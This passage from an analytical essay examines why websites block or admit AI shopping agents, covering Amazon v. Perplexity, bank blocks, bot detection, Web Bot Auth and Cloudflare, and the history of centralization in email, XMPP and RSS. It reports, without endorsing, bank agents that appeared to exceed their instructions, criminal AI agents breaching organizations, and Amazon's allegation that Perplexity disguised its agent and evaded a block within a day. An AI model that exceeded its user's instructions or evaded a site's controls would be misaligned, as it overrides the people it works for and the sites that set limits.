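On October 17, The Verge reported that other companies were also keeping agents out. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) reproduces much of the article. JPMorgan Chase and the brokerage Charles Schwab confirmed they were blocking agents from customer accounts for security reasons. Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets. Users said their agents could no longer access Cars.com and Amtrak, and other users had trouble using xAI's Grok and OpenAI's Dots on Amazon.

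These cases differ in how clearly they show deliberate blocking. The Cars.com and Amtrak reports came from users, and anti-bot software could have caused both failures. According to InternetUA, Delta told the news site TechCrunch that it had no integration for bookings through outside agents, but Delta did not confirm that it was deliberately blocking particular tools. eBay is more explicit, since its rules prohibit unauthorized agents that buy on a user's behalf.

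Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing program. Neely calls this policy "a price list, not a principle", which seems right. The model may explain why Yelp charges when many shops don't. A shop earns something when an agent buys a toaster, but Yelp may earn nothing when an agent reads its reviews and books a table elsewhere, so without a fee, *A* could be close to zero.

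Paid access is more open than a ban, but it can still exclude small assistant makers. If a site charges a flat $100,000 a year for a license, a company whose assistant sends it a million customers that year pays 10 cents for each, while a newcomer whose assistant sends a thousand pays $100 for each. If many sites adopted such fees, Meta and Google could afford them all, but the maker of an independent assistant that works only for its users probably couldn't. A charge per visit would be fairer to newcomers.

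### Platforms that invite agents in

Shopify, which supplies software for online stores, has opened its network of storefronts to AI agents. This fits the model well, because many of its merchants are small shops that a buyer would otherwise never hear of, and because Shopify doesn't depend on shoppers browsing one big marketplace full of sponsored products. But not every merchant makes the choice individually. Neely mentions that Google has automatically enrolled Shopify merchants in checkout through agents.

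Walmart is a harder case because it has a large direct business to protect. In October it announced the Agent Gateway, a connection for developers, together with Agent Profiles for customers and terms for agents, in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). Customers can approve every purchase or let an agent buy up to a spending limit, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Walmart says it is offering agents a separate route because its ordinary website is slow and error-prone for them, EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports.

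Walmart also admits Muse on terms that protect its own business. In late November Walmart brought its Black Friday deals into Muse, but Muse can't see a customer's Walmart shopping history, according to AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). Manic (2026) writes in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. An agent browsing Walmart's ordinary website would at least start from the same pages as a human shopper.

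Walmart can raise *A* because it controls the product list and the data. If a gateway raised *A* from $6 to $8 in the earlier example, admission would pay once *s* passed 20%. This may be why some platforms prefer a gateway to a ban or free access. A platform can admit agents and still act as a gatekeeper, as Walmart does.

Most of the autumn's progress came through deals between specific companies. Gap, Sephora and Best Buy let Muse shop on their sites. Muse launched in Britain on November 27 with eight retail partners, including ASOS and Sainsbury's, according to AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026). These deals give Muse's users more shops to choose from, but they do much less for an open network, because an assistant maker without Meta's audience may not be offered the same deals.

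### The security case

The case for blocking agents is strongest at banks. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, said in October that some agents use shared login details and read information off the screen to move money. An agent with a customer's password can do everything the customer can, and the bank may not be able to tell which of them acted. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes similar worries about credentials and permissions at other large banks.

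Even an honest agent can make a mistake. If one customer in a thousand loses $10,000 to a wrong transfer and the bank has to cover it, the average cost is $10 per customer. The last row of the table shows this case, in which admitting agents loses money no matter how many customers leave. A shop that has to take back an unwanted toaster loses much less. It is unclear how often agents make such errors. Axios reported that some agents in bank accounts appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

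Some of the evidence for blocking outside agents on security grounds concerns agents used by criminals rather than customers' own assistants. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance note about a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly breached at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 card records. Banks have good reason to defend themselves against such attacks, but blocking customers' assistants wouldn't stop criminals who break in by other means.

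### Telling the two motives apart

A company can have both motives, and one measure can serve both. For example, keeping purchase history from Muse protects customers' privacy and also keeps valuable data from Meta, so that measure isn't evidence of which motive mattered more. Several other facts are more useful for judging that.

A company has a stronger security case for blocking agents if it offers a safer route. JPMorgan still lets customers share data through open banking, which uses a dedicated connection that the customer authorizes, so the agent never needs the password. The German bank Scalable Capital went further in August 2026, Hong reports, by letting ChatGPT, Claude and Grok place trades that the user approved, but not make payments or withdraw money. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, also said that the bank was building its own tools, so security may not be its only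 reason for restricting outside agents.

The scope of a block can also indicate a platform's motives. Worries about passwords justify keeping agents out of accounts, but they don't explain why Amazon also tried to exclude ChatGPT-User from public product pages. Amazon may have wanted to limit extra traffic or protect its advertising revenue. A platform's willingness to admit agents for a fee also suggests a motive other than security, because payment doesn't make an agent safer unless it comes with security conditions.

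The rules a company sets for outside agents can also be compared with how its own agents behave. Amazon's Buy for Me feature buys other brands' products on those brands' websites. If Amazon's agent identifies itself there and respects any brand that refuses it, the company is following the principle it applied to Muse. Otherwise, Amazon seems to apply that principle only when it is convenient.

Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing Poppy, a protocol for personal agents to identify themselves and get the customer's permission. It may soon provide a better test of why Amazon blocks Muse. If Muse adopts Poppy and Amazon still blocks Muse, the reason can no longer be a lack of identification. Amazon could still object to Muse's access to account pages, but a limit like Walmart's would address that objection.

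The most direct evidence would be rates of fraud, unauthorized purchases and disputed orders for agents and for comparable customers who shop in person. The companies' public explanations for the blocks describe risks instead of giving these rates. Walmart is well placed to make the comparison because Agent Profiles keep agents' purchases separate from a customer's personal orders.

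## Whether a website can keep a user's agent out

A platform can try to keep agents out by suing or by building software that detects and blocks them. A platform with the law on its side may still fail to detect an agent, and software may easily block an agent that breaks no law. In the United States, the main legal test so far is Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, over an agent that acted with customers' authorization but without Amazon's.

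### The lawsuit and the injunction

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products weren't allowed in its store. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Perplexity replied that customers were using their own assistant and that their login details never left their devices, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025).

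Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond what it was authorized to do, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

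On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. She had called the decision a close call in a tentative ruling, but she found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission and without Amazon's. The cost of the time Amazon's employees spent building tools to block Comet easily exceeded the $5,000 threshold. Perplexity appealed, and Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that a series of stays kept the injunction from taking effect.

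### Why the appeals court said the user does the accessing

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out the injunction. Its reasoning depends on how the Assistant works. If a customer asks it to buy a kettle, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The browser on the customer's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
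2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which product to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore guide the shopping but never contact Amazon's servers. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't navigate a store by itself, and that Perplexity was responsible for the Assistant's actions because its servers directed them.

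In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Judge Milan Smith wrote for the three-judge panel that the law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that Perplexity's Assistant is a tool rather than a person. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) treats this point as the basis of the decision, but it can't settle the case alone, because "whoever" includes companies such as Perplexity. The meaning of "access" matters more. The Supreme Court has defined it as entering a computer system, and Smith concluded that Perplexity doesn't enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions, because the customer is the one who enters them, with the Assistant's help.

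At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung had instead suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and that Perplexity then enters the site, Stockopedia reports. The panel in effect decided that the customer keeps the key and enters the site, while Perplexity gives directions from outside.

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and if Perplexity were breaking it, customers who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of helping the company do so.

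Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's contacts from several social networks, and its software sent invitations to users' friends through Facebook. The court held Power liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop, even though its users had agreed. Smith distinguished the case mainly because the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had examined only whether that access was authorized. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out that the panel did not overturn *Power Ventures*, so if a court finds that an agent's provider did access a site, the user's permission may not protect the provider once the site has objected.

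The panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak too. Amazon argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option. Smith considered a worse shopping experience more abstract than the harms in earlier cases, and thought it also unclear how much customers would hold the Assistant responsible after choosing to use it. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

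### What Amazon can still do

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10.

Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21 that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) observes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that this filing and Amazon's block on Meta's Muse, which began the evening before, both rely on contract law instead of hacking law. The facts are also still open to dispute, because the August ruling only assessed Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers did contact its own, its hacking claim would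 be much stronger.

Contract law is promising for Amazon because, as Smith wrote in a footnote, the panel's decision doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon can therefore forbid customers to use unapproved agents and close the accounts of those who do. Suing customers would make little sense, since a single forbidden purchase causes hardly any damage. Amazon might gain more by arguing that Perplexity induces customers to break their contracts. That would be a tort claim, and the panel didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law.

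Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's analysis, recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. In Goldman's reading, the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG, and Ticketmaster still won on several legal theories. Amazon might likewise win without the CFAA. Goldman also sees a drawback to relying on contracts. People visit many sites a day and can't check each one's terms, so they could break rules they have never read.

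The ruling makes one legal claim harder to use against one kind of agent, and only in the Ninth Circuit. It doesn't require Amazon to give the Assistant access, and Amazon remains free to block it by technical means.

### Three agents under the same ruling

The ruling's reach is clearest if one changes the agent and keeps everything else the same.

The panel decided a case about an agent in the customer's own browser. As long as the customer gives the task and the customer's computer contacts the store, the customer is probably the one accessing it.

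A provider has a weaker defense when its agent runs in the provider's own cloud. Each user's copy of Muse, for example, runs on a virtual machine that Meta hosts. Meta's computers therefore contact the store, whereas Perplexity relied most on the fact that its own did not, so the case looks more like *Power Ventures*. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reads the opinion as leaving room for liability when an agent communicates more directly with a site's servers or has greater autonomy. Smith was less specific, and left open only what would follow if a provider controlled its agent in a way that gained entry.

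A cloud provider would still have a reasonable defense. Goldman mentions the *Cablevision* case, in which a company stored customers' television recordings on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. By that logic, someone who tells a rented virtual machine to buy a kettle is the one visiting the store. A court could go either way, but a provider whose agent runs in its own cloud is taking a bigger legal risk than Perplexity did.

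The hardest case is an agent that acts without any instruction, such as one that logs in on its own to look for bargains. A standing request such as "reorder detergent whenever we run low" is still an instruction, even if the agent carries it out months later. Perplexity argued that the Assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs, but here the user has directed nothing. The provider may not have intended this particular visit either, and the agent isn't a person. Since the CFAA covers only intentional access, a court might find that nobody broke it. Or it might find that the provider intended such visits because it designed the agent to make them. That second finding seems more likely if the site had already told the provider to stop.

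The current law thus favors agents that run on people's own devices, as Kapoor and colleagues want agent advocates to do. But the protection doesn't depend on an agent's loyalty to its user, so a browser agent that steered customers toward its maker's partners would have it too.

### Recognizing an agent

To block agents by technical means, a site has to distinguish them from people, and the simplest methods depend on the agent's cooperation. One is robots.txt, a file of instructions to crawlers. Amazon used it in August 2025 to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. A program can ignore the file, and it can also misstate its *user-agent string*, the text that identifies a browser or bot to a site. Much of the Comet dispute was about this string, because Amazon wanted the Assistant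 to identify itself there, which would have made it easy to block.

Bot detection doesn't require the agent's cooperation. Detection software looks for IP addresses that belong to data centers, unusual browser settings, and clicks that are too fast or too regular for a person. An agent running in the cloud is often given away by its address. An agent in a customer's browser is much harder to catch because it uses the customer's home connection, a real browser and an account with years of ordinary purchases. This is also the kind of agent that is hardest to sue over under the CFAA. Stricter detection rules would catch more of these agents but would also lock out more people.

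Blocks may not last long, either. Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on August 19, 2025, and its complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that evaded it, as PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself. If Amazon's account is right, a determined developer can get past a block by one of the world's largest technology companies in a day, and a small hotel has little chance of doing better alone.

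### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth approaches the problem from the other side, by letting agents that want to be recognized prove who runs them. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google drafted it at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It works in three steps:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own web domain.
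2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The site looks up the public key and checks the signature.

An impostor can write "Muse" in the user-agent string but can't produce Meta's signature, and a signature copied from one site won't work on another. A hotel's website could use these signatures to admit a few operators it trusts while refusing other automated traffic.

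A Web Bot Auth signature shows who operates the agent, but not whether a customer authorized the visit or whether the agent will behave well. Visa has built credentials for shopping agents on the same technique to supply some of this information. Signing also suits cloud agents better than local ones, because a key stored inside a browser on millions of computers won't stay secret for long. An operator that expects a refusal has no reason to sign, so Web Bot Auth helps sites that want to admit some agents much more than sites that want to admit none.

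Signing is fairly open, since any operator can create keys without asking permission. But a hotel learns very little from an unknown operator's valid signature, and someone has to decide which operators deserve trust.

### Cloudflare's default settings

Small sites usually leave that decision to a security company, the most important being Cloudflare. Its network sits between visitors and, by its own count, about a fifth of all websites, so it can inspect requests before they reach a site. In July 2025, it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers per page. In September 2026, in "The Internet has a second audience", Cloudflare presented controls that let sites sort, refuse or charge automated visitors.

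Cloudflare can fairly say that it only supplies tools for blocking agents, since each site's owner makes the final choice. But its default settings still matter because many owners never change them. Suppose that Cloudflare's default refused unknown agents and that nine in ten of its customers kept it. (This is an illustration, not a description of its current settings.) A new assistant would lose access to 18% of websites. If a trip needed three unrelated sites, all three would admit the assistant only about 55% of the time (0.82³ ≈ 0.55). The assistant would fail on almost half of such trips, and few travellers would keep using it.

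In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around sites' restrictions. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the crawlers. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused visits made at a user's request with crawling. Whoever was right, one company's judgment changed how a large number of sites treated Perplexity.

Cloudflare's default settings can therefore make it a gatekeeper for small sites. It doesn't control access to the whole network, because Amazon makes its own decisions about agents and any site can change its settings or hire a competitor. Cloudflare's power would be easier to accept if it recognized any operator with a valid key until that operator misbehaved, and let operators appeal removal from its list.

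### Access rights in the European Union

European Union law gives agents no general right to enter a website on a customer's behalf. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court held that a company's terms may restrict automated copying of a database that neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects. An airline in Europe can often rely on contract to keep agents out, much as Amazon now does in California.

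The Digital Markets Act comes closest to a right of access. Its duties apply to platforms that the European Commission has designated, including Amazon's marketplace and Booking.com. Three of its provisions could help outside agents:

- Article 6(9) lets users, and third parties they authorize, obtain the data that users provide or generate on a designated platform, free of charge and in real time. A customer could have Amazon send their order history to an outside assistant, but the assistant would gain no right to place an order.
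- Article 6(7) requires designated operating systems and virtual assistants to give other companies' products the same access to a device's features as the owner's own products get. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI services on Google's Android. This can help an agent work on a phone, but it doesn't get the agent into a shop.
- Article 7 requires designated messaging services, such as WhatsApp, to work with rivals. It covers messages between people and has no equivalent for shopping.

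None of these duties applies to a railway or an individual hotel. The Commission had to evaluate the Act by May 2026, but a duty to accept orders from agents would probably need new legislation.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive shows what such legislation could look like. It requires banks to let licensed firms read a customer's payment account or start a payment from it if the customer agrees. A bank can refuse a firm only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorized access. This is close to the certified delegation that Zhang and Xu recommend, and it gives European customers a right that JPMorgan's customers don't have when the bank blocks their agents. But only licensed firms have this right of access, so the maker of a small independent assistant would need a license or have to work through a company that has one.

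## How email, instant messaging and RSS became more centralized

Even if every website let agents in, a few companies could still end up controlling an open network of agents. Anyone can use free protocols to run a mail or chat server or publish a news feed. Yet most people now depend on a few large companies for these services, or on closed services that replaced them.

Nottingham's essay for protocol designers, *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518), calls an internet function centralized when one entity or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" it. By this definition, a service that runs in a hundred data centers is still centralized if one company controls them all.

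Five causes account for most of the recentralization of these older networks:

- *Spam control.* Receivers distrust strangers, which favors large senders with an established reputation.
- *Economies of scale.* A company with a billion mailboxes spends less on each one than a company with fifty.
- *Better products.* People move to a service because it has better search, more storage or a nicer app.
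- *Withdrawal.* A dominant operator stops exchanging messages with the others.
- *Slow change.* Independent operators take years to adopt an improvement that a single company can release overnight.

They need different remedies. A law can forbid withdrawal, for example, but it can't make a small mail server as cheap to run as Gmail.

### Who receives the world's email

A mail server with a message for a hotel looks up the hotel's domain in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. An entry called the MX record names the server that accepts the hotel's mail. These records are public, so researchers can count how many domains rely on each email provider.

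Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* measured who receives email for the million most popular domains, about 659,000 of which have MX records. Of the domains with MX records, 44.6% ran their own mail server in 2016, and 22.4% did on July 18, 2026. In 2026, Google received the mail of 21.8% and Microsoft that of 16.8%, while the next largest named provider, the security company Proofpoint, had 1.9%. Google and Microsoft's combined share was therefore 38.6%, up from about 24% of popular domains in *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020).

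Those shares understate how often the two companies handle a conversation, because every email has both a sender and a recipient. For two of these domains picked at random, the chance that Google or Microsoft receives mail for at least one is about 62% (1 − 0.614²). A business that runs its own server therefore still often exchanges mail with theirs.

Berezin's figures for self-hosting are probably too high, because a server's name can hide who runs it. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of gsipartners.com, whose MX record named a server under its own domain, although the server's greeting and security certificate belonged to Google. Using such evidence, the paper estimates that self-hosting fell from 11.7% in 2017 to 7.9% in 2021 among 93,538 domains that stayed popular throughout. Berezin also had to use a different list of popular domains for the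 years before 2022. The level of self-hosting is therefore uncertain, but both methods show a clear decline.

*State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026), however, examined a broader set of 30.3 million domains of all kinds and found that Google and Microsoft together served only 21.6% of them. The twenty largest providers served 47%, and many smaller ones served the other 53%. Rob gives two counts for Google, but even the higher one, 4.5 million domains, is only about 15% of the total.

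| Domains counted | Date | Google | Microsoft | Own server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular domains, judged by the server's name | July 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| Consistently popular domains, judged mainly by the server's response | June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| 30.3 million domains of all kinds, judged by the server's name | May 2026 | 12.0% | 9.6% | Not given |

The long tail of email providers consists mostly of web hosting companies that bundle email with websites. Very few small sites run their own mail servers. In Liu and colleagues' random sample of 580,537 .com domains, only 1,836 (0.3%) did. Some hosting companies resell the largest providers' email services. GoDaddy's customers, who make up 4.5% of Rob's domains, get their email from Microsoft, which raises Microsoft's real share above 14%.

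The answer also depends on whether one counts domains or mailboxes. A hypothetical town might have 90 small firms with two mailboxes each, all hosted by a local company, and 10 large employers with 500 mailboxes each, hosted by Google or Microsoft. Google and Microsoft would then serve 10% of the town's domains but about 97% of its mailboxes. A count of popular domains falls in between, because large organizations make up a larger share of popular domains than of all domains.

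Counting domains can also overstate the share of email that large services handle. In 2016, Henze, Sanford and Hohlfeld found in *Veiled in Clouds?* that 52% of .com, .net and .org domains used a large outside email service. But in the 31 million messages they examined from public archives and 20 volunteers' mailboxes, such services had handled only 13% to 25% of the mail received that year. GoDaddy alone accounted for 35% of the domains, and many of its addresses may never have received a message.

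Concentration also varies by country. Seijsener's *From Diversity to Dominance* compared five European country domains in 2025 and found that the five largest providers' combined share ranged from 29.1% in Slovakia to 70.1% in Estonia. A local company led in every country, but Microsoft was growing in all of them.

For a hotel that emails its guests, the most useful measure is Google's share of mailboxes, which is roughly the share of guests the hotel can't reach if Google rejects its mail. None of these studies measured Google's mailbox share directly.

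### Open standards on the largest receivers' terms

Email originally let anyone write any sender's address on a message. Three open standards now make this harder:

- *SPF* lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- *DKIM* has the sending server sign each message, much as Web Bot Auth has an agent's operator sign requests. The public key is in the domain's DNS records.
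- *DMARC* ties both checks to the address that the reader sees. The owner publishes a policy that asks receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

A small hotel can adopt all three for free. But spammers can authenticate their own domains too, so receivers still judge senders with private filters and reputation records. Nottingham points out that a small operator suffers badly and has little recourse when a large mail server rejects its messages. Berezin tells one such operator that Hotmail's refusals almost always come from Microsoft's internal block list, and that requests for removal sometimes go unanswered.

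In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three standards. Google applied the rules to anyone who sent about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. It also required them to make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing mail and to keep their complaint rate below 0.3%. These rules are sensible and protect users, but two companies set them, and senders had to comply because so many of their recipients used Gmail or Yahoo.

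The large receivers' requirements strongly affect what senders do. Berezin finds that the rules clearly increased the number of domains with a DMARC record, which is now 458,467. Google and Yahoo let senders ask receivers to do nothing about messages that fail DMARC, and many senders didn't adopt a stricter policy. The owners of only 46.9% of the domains with a record ask receivers to quarantine or reject every message that fails.

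Email is still open in the sense that anyone can run a server without permission. A newcomer can set one up in an afternoon but may have to send mail responsibly for months before Gmail reliably delivers it.

### Why Google Talk joined XMPP and then left

XMPP, an open protocol for instant messaging, works much like email:

1. Anna has an address such as anna@example.org and logs in to that server.
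2. When she writes to ben@example.net, her server looks up Ben's server in the DNS and connects to it.
3. The servers check each other's domains, and Ben's server delivers the message. If Ben has agreed, Anna can also see whether he is online.

Google launched Google Talk on XMPP in 2005 and opened it to other servers in January 2006. Google was then a newcomer to instant messaging, which AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo dominated in the United States. In May 2013, Google introduced Hangouts as the replacement for Talk and didn't connect it to outside servers. Google said this was because few other large networks had opened theirs.

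Both decisions made commercial sense. Suppose everyone's contacts are spread evenly across all services. When a service with 10% of users connects to the rest, its users can reach ten times as many people, while users of a service with 90% can reach only about a ninth more. If the large service later disconnects, its users lose a tenth of their contacts and everyone else loses nine-tenths. People on the small services then have a strong reason to move to the large one. Google never had 90% of instant messaging, but it was probably by far the largest service that accepted outside XMPP servers.

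Google was free to leave XMPP because federation is voluntary. Nottingham notes that many of the largest XMPP services never connected to others, and that some operators deliberately kept their users on a single service. WhatsApp, for instance, built its system on a version of XMPP and kept it closed.

### What WhatsApp's duty to connect has produced

The European Union has tried to reverse this by law. Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act requires Meta to connect WhatsApp and Messenger, free of charge, to rival apps whose providers request it. The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* sets out three stages for WhatsApp: messages between two people from March 2024, group chats from September 2025, and voice and video calls from September 2027.

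Progress has been slow. The first two outside apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected to WhatsApp in November 2025, some 20 months after the duty began. Group chats opened on December 4, 2026, and only BirdyChat, now called Balsio, supports them so far. Stan notes in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* (2026) that neither partner is a major rival. Balsio limits mixed groups to 20 people, according to GeekRadar's *WhatsApp opens group chats to Balsio in Europe. Here’s what members share* (2026).

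Meta isn't responsible for all of the delay, since the duty applies only when another company asks to connect. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) said that group chats would follow once its partners were ready. Outside apps must also match WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a chat read it. This protects users but makes more work for small developers.

WhatsApp's default setting may matter more than any of this. Digitec's tester found that third-party chats are off by default, so a Balsio user can reach only those WhatsApp contacts who have turned them on. If one in twenty WhatsApp users has done so (an illustrative figure), someone who moves to Balsio would be unable to message 95% of their WhatsApp contacts.

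The European Commission (2026) reasonably counts new messaging apps among the law's benefits, but the only sign of demand so far is BirdyChat's 50,000-person waiting list, which PPC Land reported. The duty has shown that a dominant messaging service can connect to outsiders without giving up encryption, but it hasn't yet given many people a practical way to leave WhatsApp.

### Why podcasts stayed open

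RSS is a file format for listing a website's newest items. A program called a feed reader fetches the files its user has chosen and shows the new items together. Google Reader, launched in 2005, became the most popular feed reader. Google closed it on July 1, 2013, citing declining use.

This disrupted users much less than the end of Google Talk's federation, because they could download their list of subscriptions and load it into a competitor such as Feedly, and every feed kept working. Even so, RSS didn't recover its place in everyday news reading. Many people preferred Facebook and Twitter, which ranked posts and showed what friends had shared. Publishers also had little reason to promote a format that let people read articles without seeing the advertisements.

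Podcasts also use RSS, with links to audio files, and their feeds are still widely used. This is probably mainly because the advertisements are part of the recording. A podcaster earns money whichever app plays the episode, and so has a reason to make the show available in all of them. Spotify spent heavily on exclusive shows from 2019, but later returned some of its biggest, including Joe Rogan's, to other apps.

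With outside agents, hotels are in the podcasters' position, and shopping sites that rely on sponsored listings are in the newspapers'.

Podcasts also avoided email's spam problem because an app fetches only the feeds its user has chosen. Anyone can publish a feed, but Apple, Spotify and YouTube decide which shows most listeners see first.

### Can an open protocol keep up?

Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, argued in *Reflections* (moxie0, 2016) that federated protocols can't change fast enough to compete because every independent operator has to adopt each improvement. He thought email and XMPP were stuck in the late 1990s. Email still had no general end-to-end encryption, whereas WhatsApp had brought it to more than a billion people with one software update.

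Marlinspike considered XMPP's optional extensions part of the problem. If Anna's app supports video and Ben's doesn't, they can't use video together, and neither knows in advance what will work.

Marlinspike also doubted that federation gives people much independence. He ran his own mail server, yet nearly everyone he wrote to seemed to use Gmail. Phone numbers had made it easier to switch between closed messaging apps, because people's contacts were already in their phones. He thought changing apps was often easier than changing an email address.

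The developers of Matrix, a newer federated messaging protocol, accepted much of this when they replied in early 2020. Building Matrix had taken about six times as long as building a similar centralized system, and their own server had about 35% of the network's visible active users. They argued that the delay was worth it because people could choose who held their data and still talk to everyone on the network. Someone who leaves a closed app has to persuade their friends to install another one.

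Later events support both sides. Marlinspike was right that end-to-end encryption wouldn't become widespread in email, but too optimistic about how easily users could switch services. Ten years later, WhatsApp's position was still strong enough for the EU to regulate it. Open protocols also change more than he claimed. HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, had seemed frozen since 1997, but major new versions came out in 2015 and 2022. Both built on earlier work by Google, which could test it at scale because it ran a leading browser and some of the busiest websites. An open protocol can therefore change quickly, but it helps if a few companies already control much of the network.

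### What standards can do

Marlinspike concluded that his own service should be centralized. Nottingham, more moderately, concludes that open standards are necessary for decentralization but can't guarantee it. A standards body can't make anyone federate, and refusing to approve protocols that allow concentration would achieve little, since nearly all protocols allow it, including the ones the web runs on.

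Nottingham still thinks designers can make concentration less likely or less harmful. They can make it easy to switch providers, which requires a specification complete enough for one provider's software to replace another's. A vague standard with many optional extensions gives the largest company a chance to make its own extensions the standard in practice. Agent protocols could have this problem with identity and payment, which A2A leaves largely to other systems.

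Designers can also limit what intermediaries can do. Nottingham recommends that a third party join a conversation only when one of the main parties deliberately brings it in, and that it see no more than it needs. On the early web, network operators could insert machines that read and altered pages without either side knowing. Encrypted connections largely ended this. Encryption would also let a relay store an offer for a hotel's agent without reading it. It would do less to restrain a directory, because a directory has to read the hotels' descriptions to rank them.

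Some central points are unavoidable because two parties who have never met usually need a third to find each other, which Nottingham calls the "rendezvous problem". Oversight can make these points safer. For example, ICANN, which coordinates domain names, includes governments, companies and users in its governance. Laws can also help by requiring a dominant company to use an open standard, although WhatsApp's experience suggests that such a requirement also needs good default settings.

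### Which causes carry over to agents

Agents reduce the problem of slow change more than any other problem, because they can translate between formats. A new XMPP feature worked only between apps that had adopted it, but a hotel can add an option for late arrival without waiting for every assistant's developer to support it.

But translation can't replace every kind of upgrade. If the hotel starts requiring a signed proof of payment, the assistant needs the right key, however well it understands the request. Encryption also limits translation, because a translator between two systems must be able to read the messages it converts. Email's slowest improvements were security upgrades like these, so agents may also have trouble upgrading security, even if ordinary messages become easy to translate.

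Translation also gives some protection against withdrawal. If Google Talk's users had had capable agents in 2013, an agent could have logged in to both Hangouts and another service and carried messages between them. Microsoft tried something similar in 1999, when its messaging program let people log in to AOL's network with their AOL accounts. AOL kept changing its servers to lock the program out, and Microsoft gave up within months. Modern agents would adapt faster, but a dominant operator can still close accounts or change its terms. In June 2026, the EU had to order Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' access to WhatsApp, as ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports.

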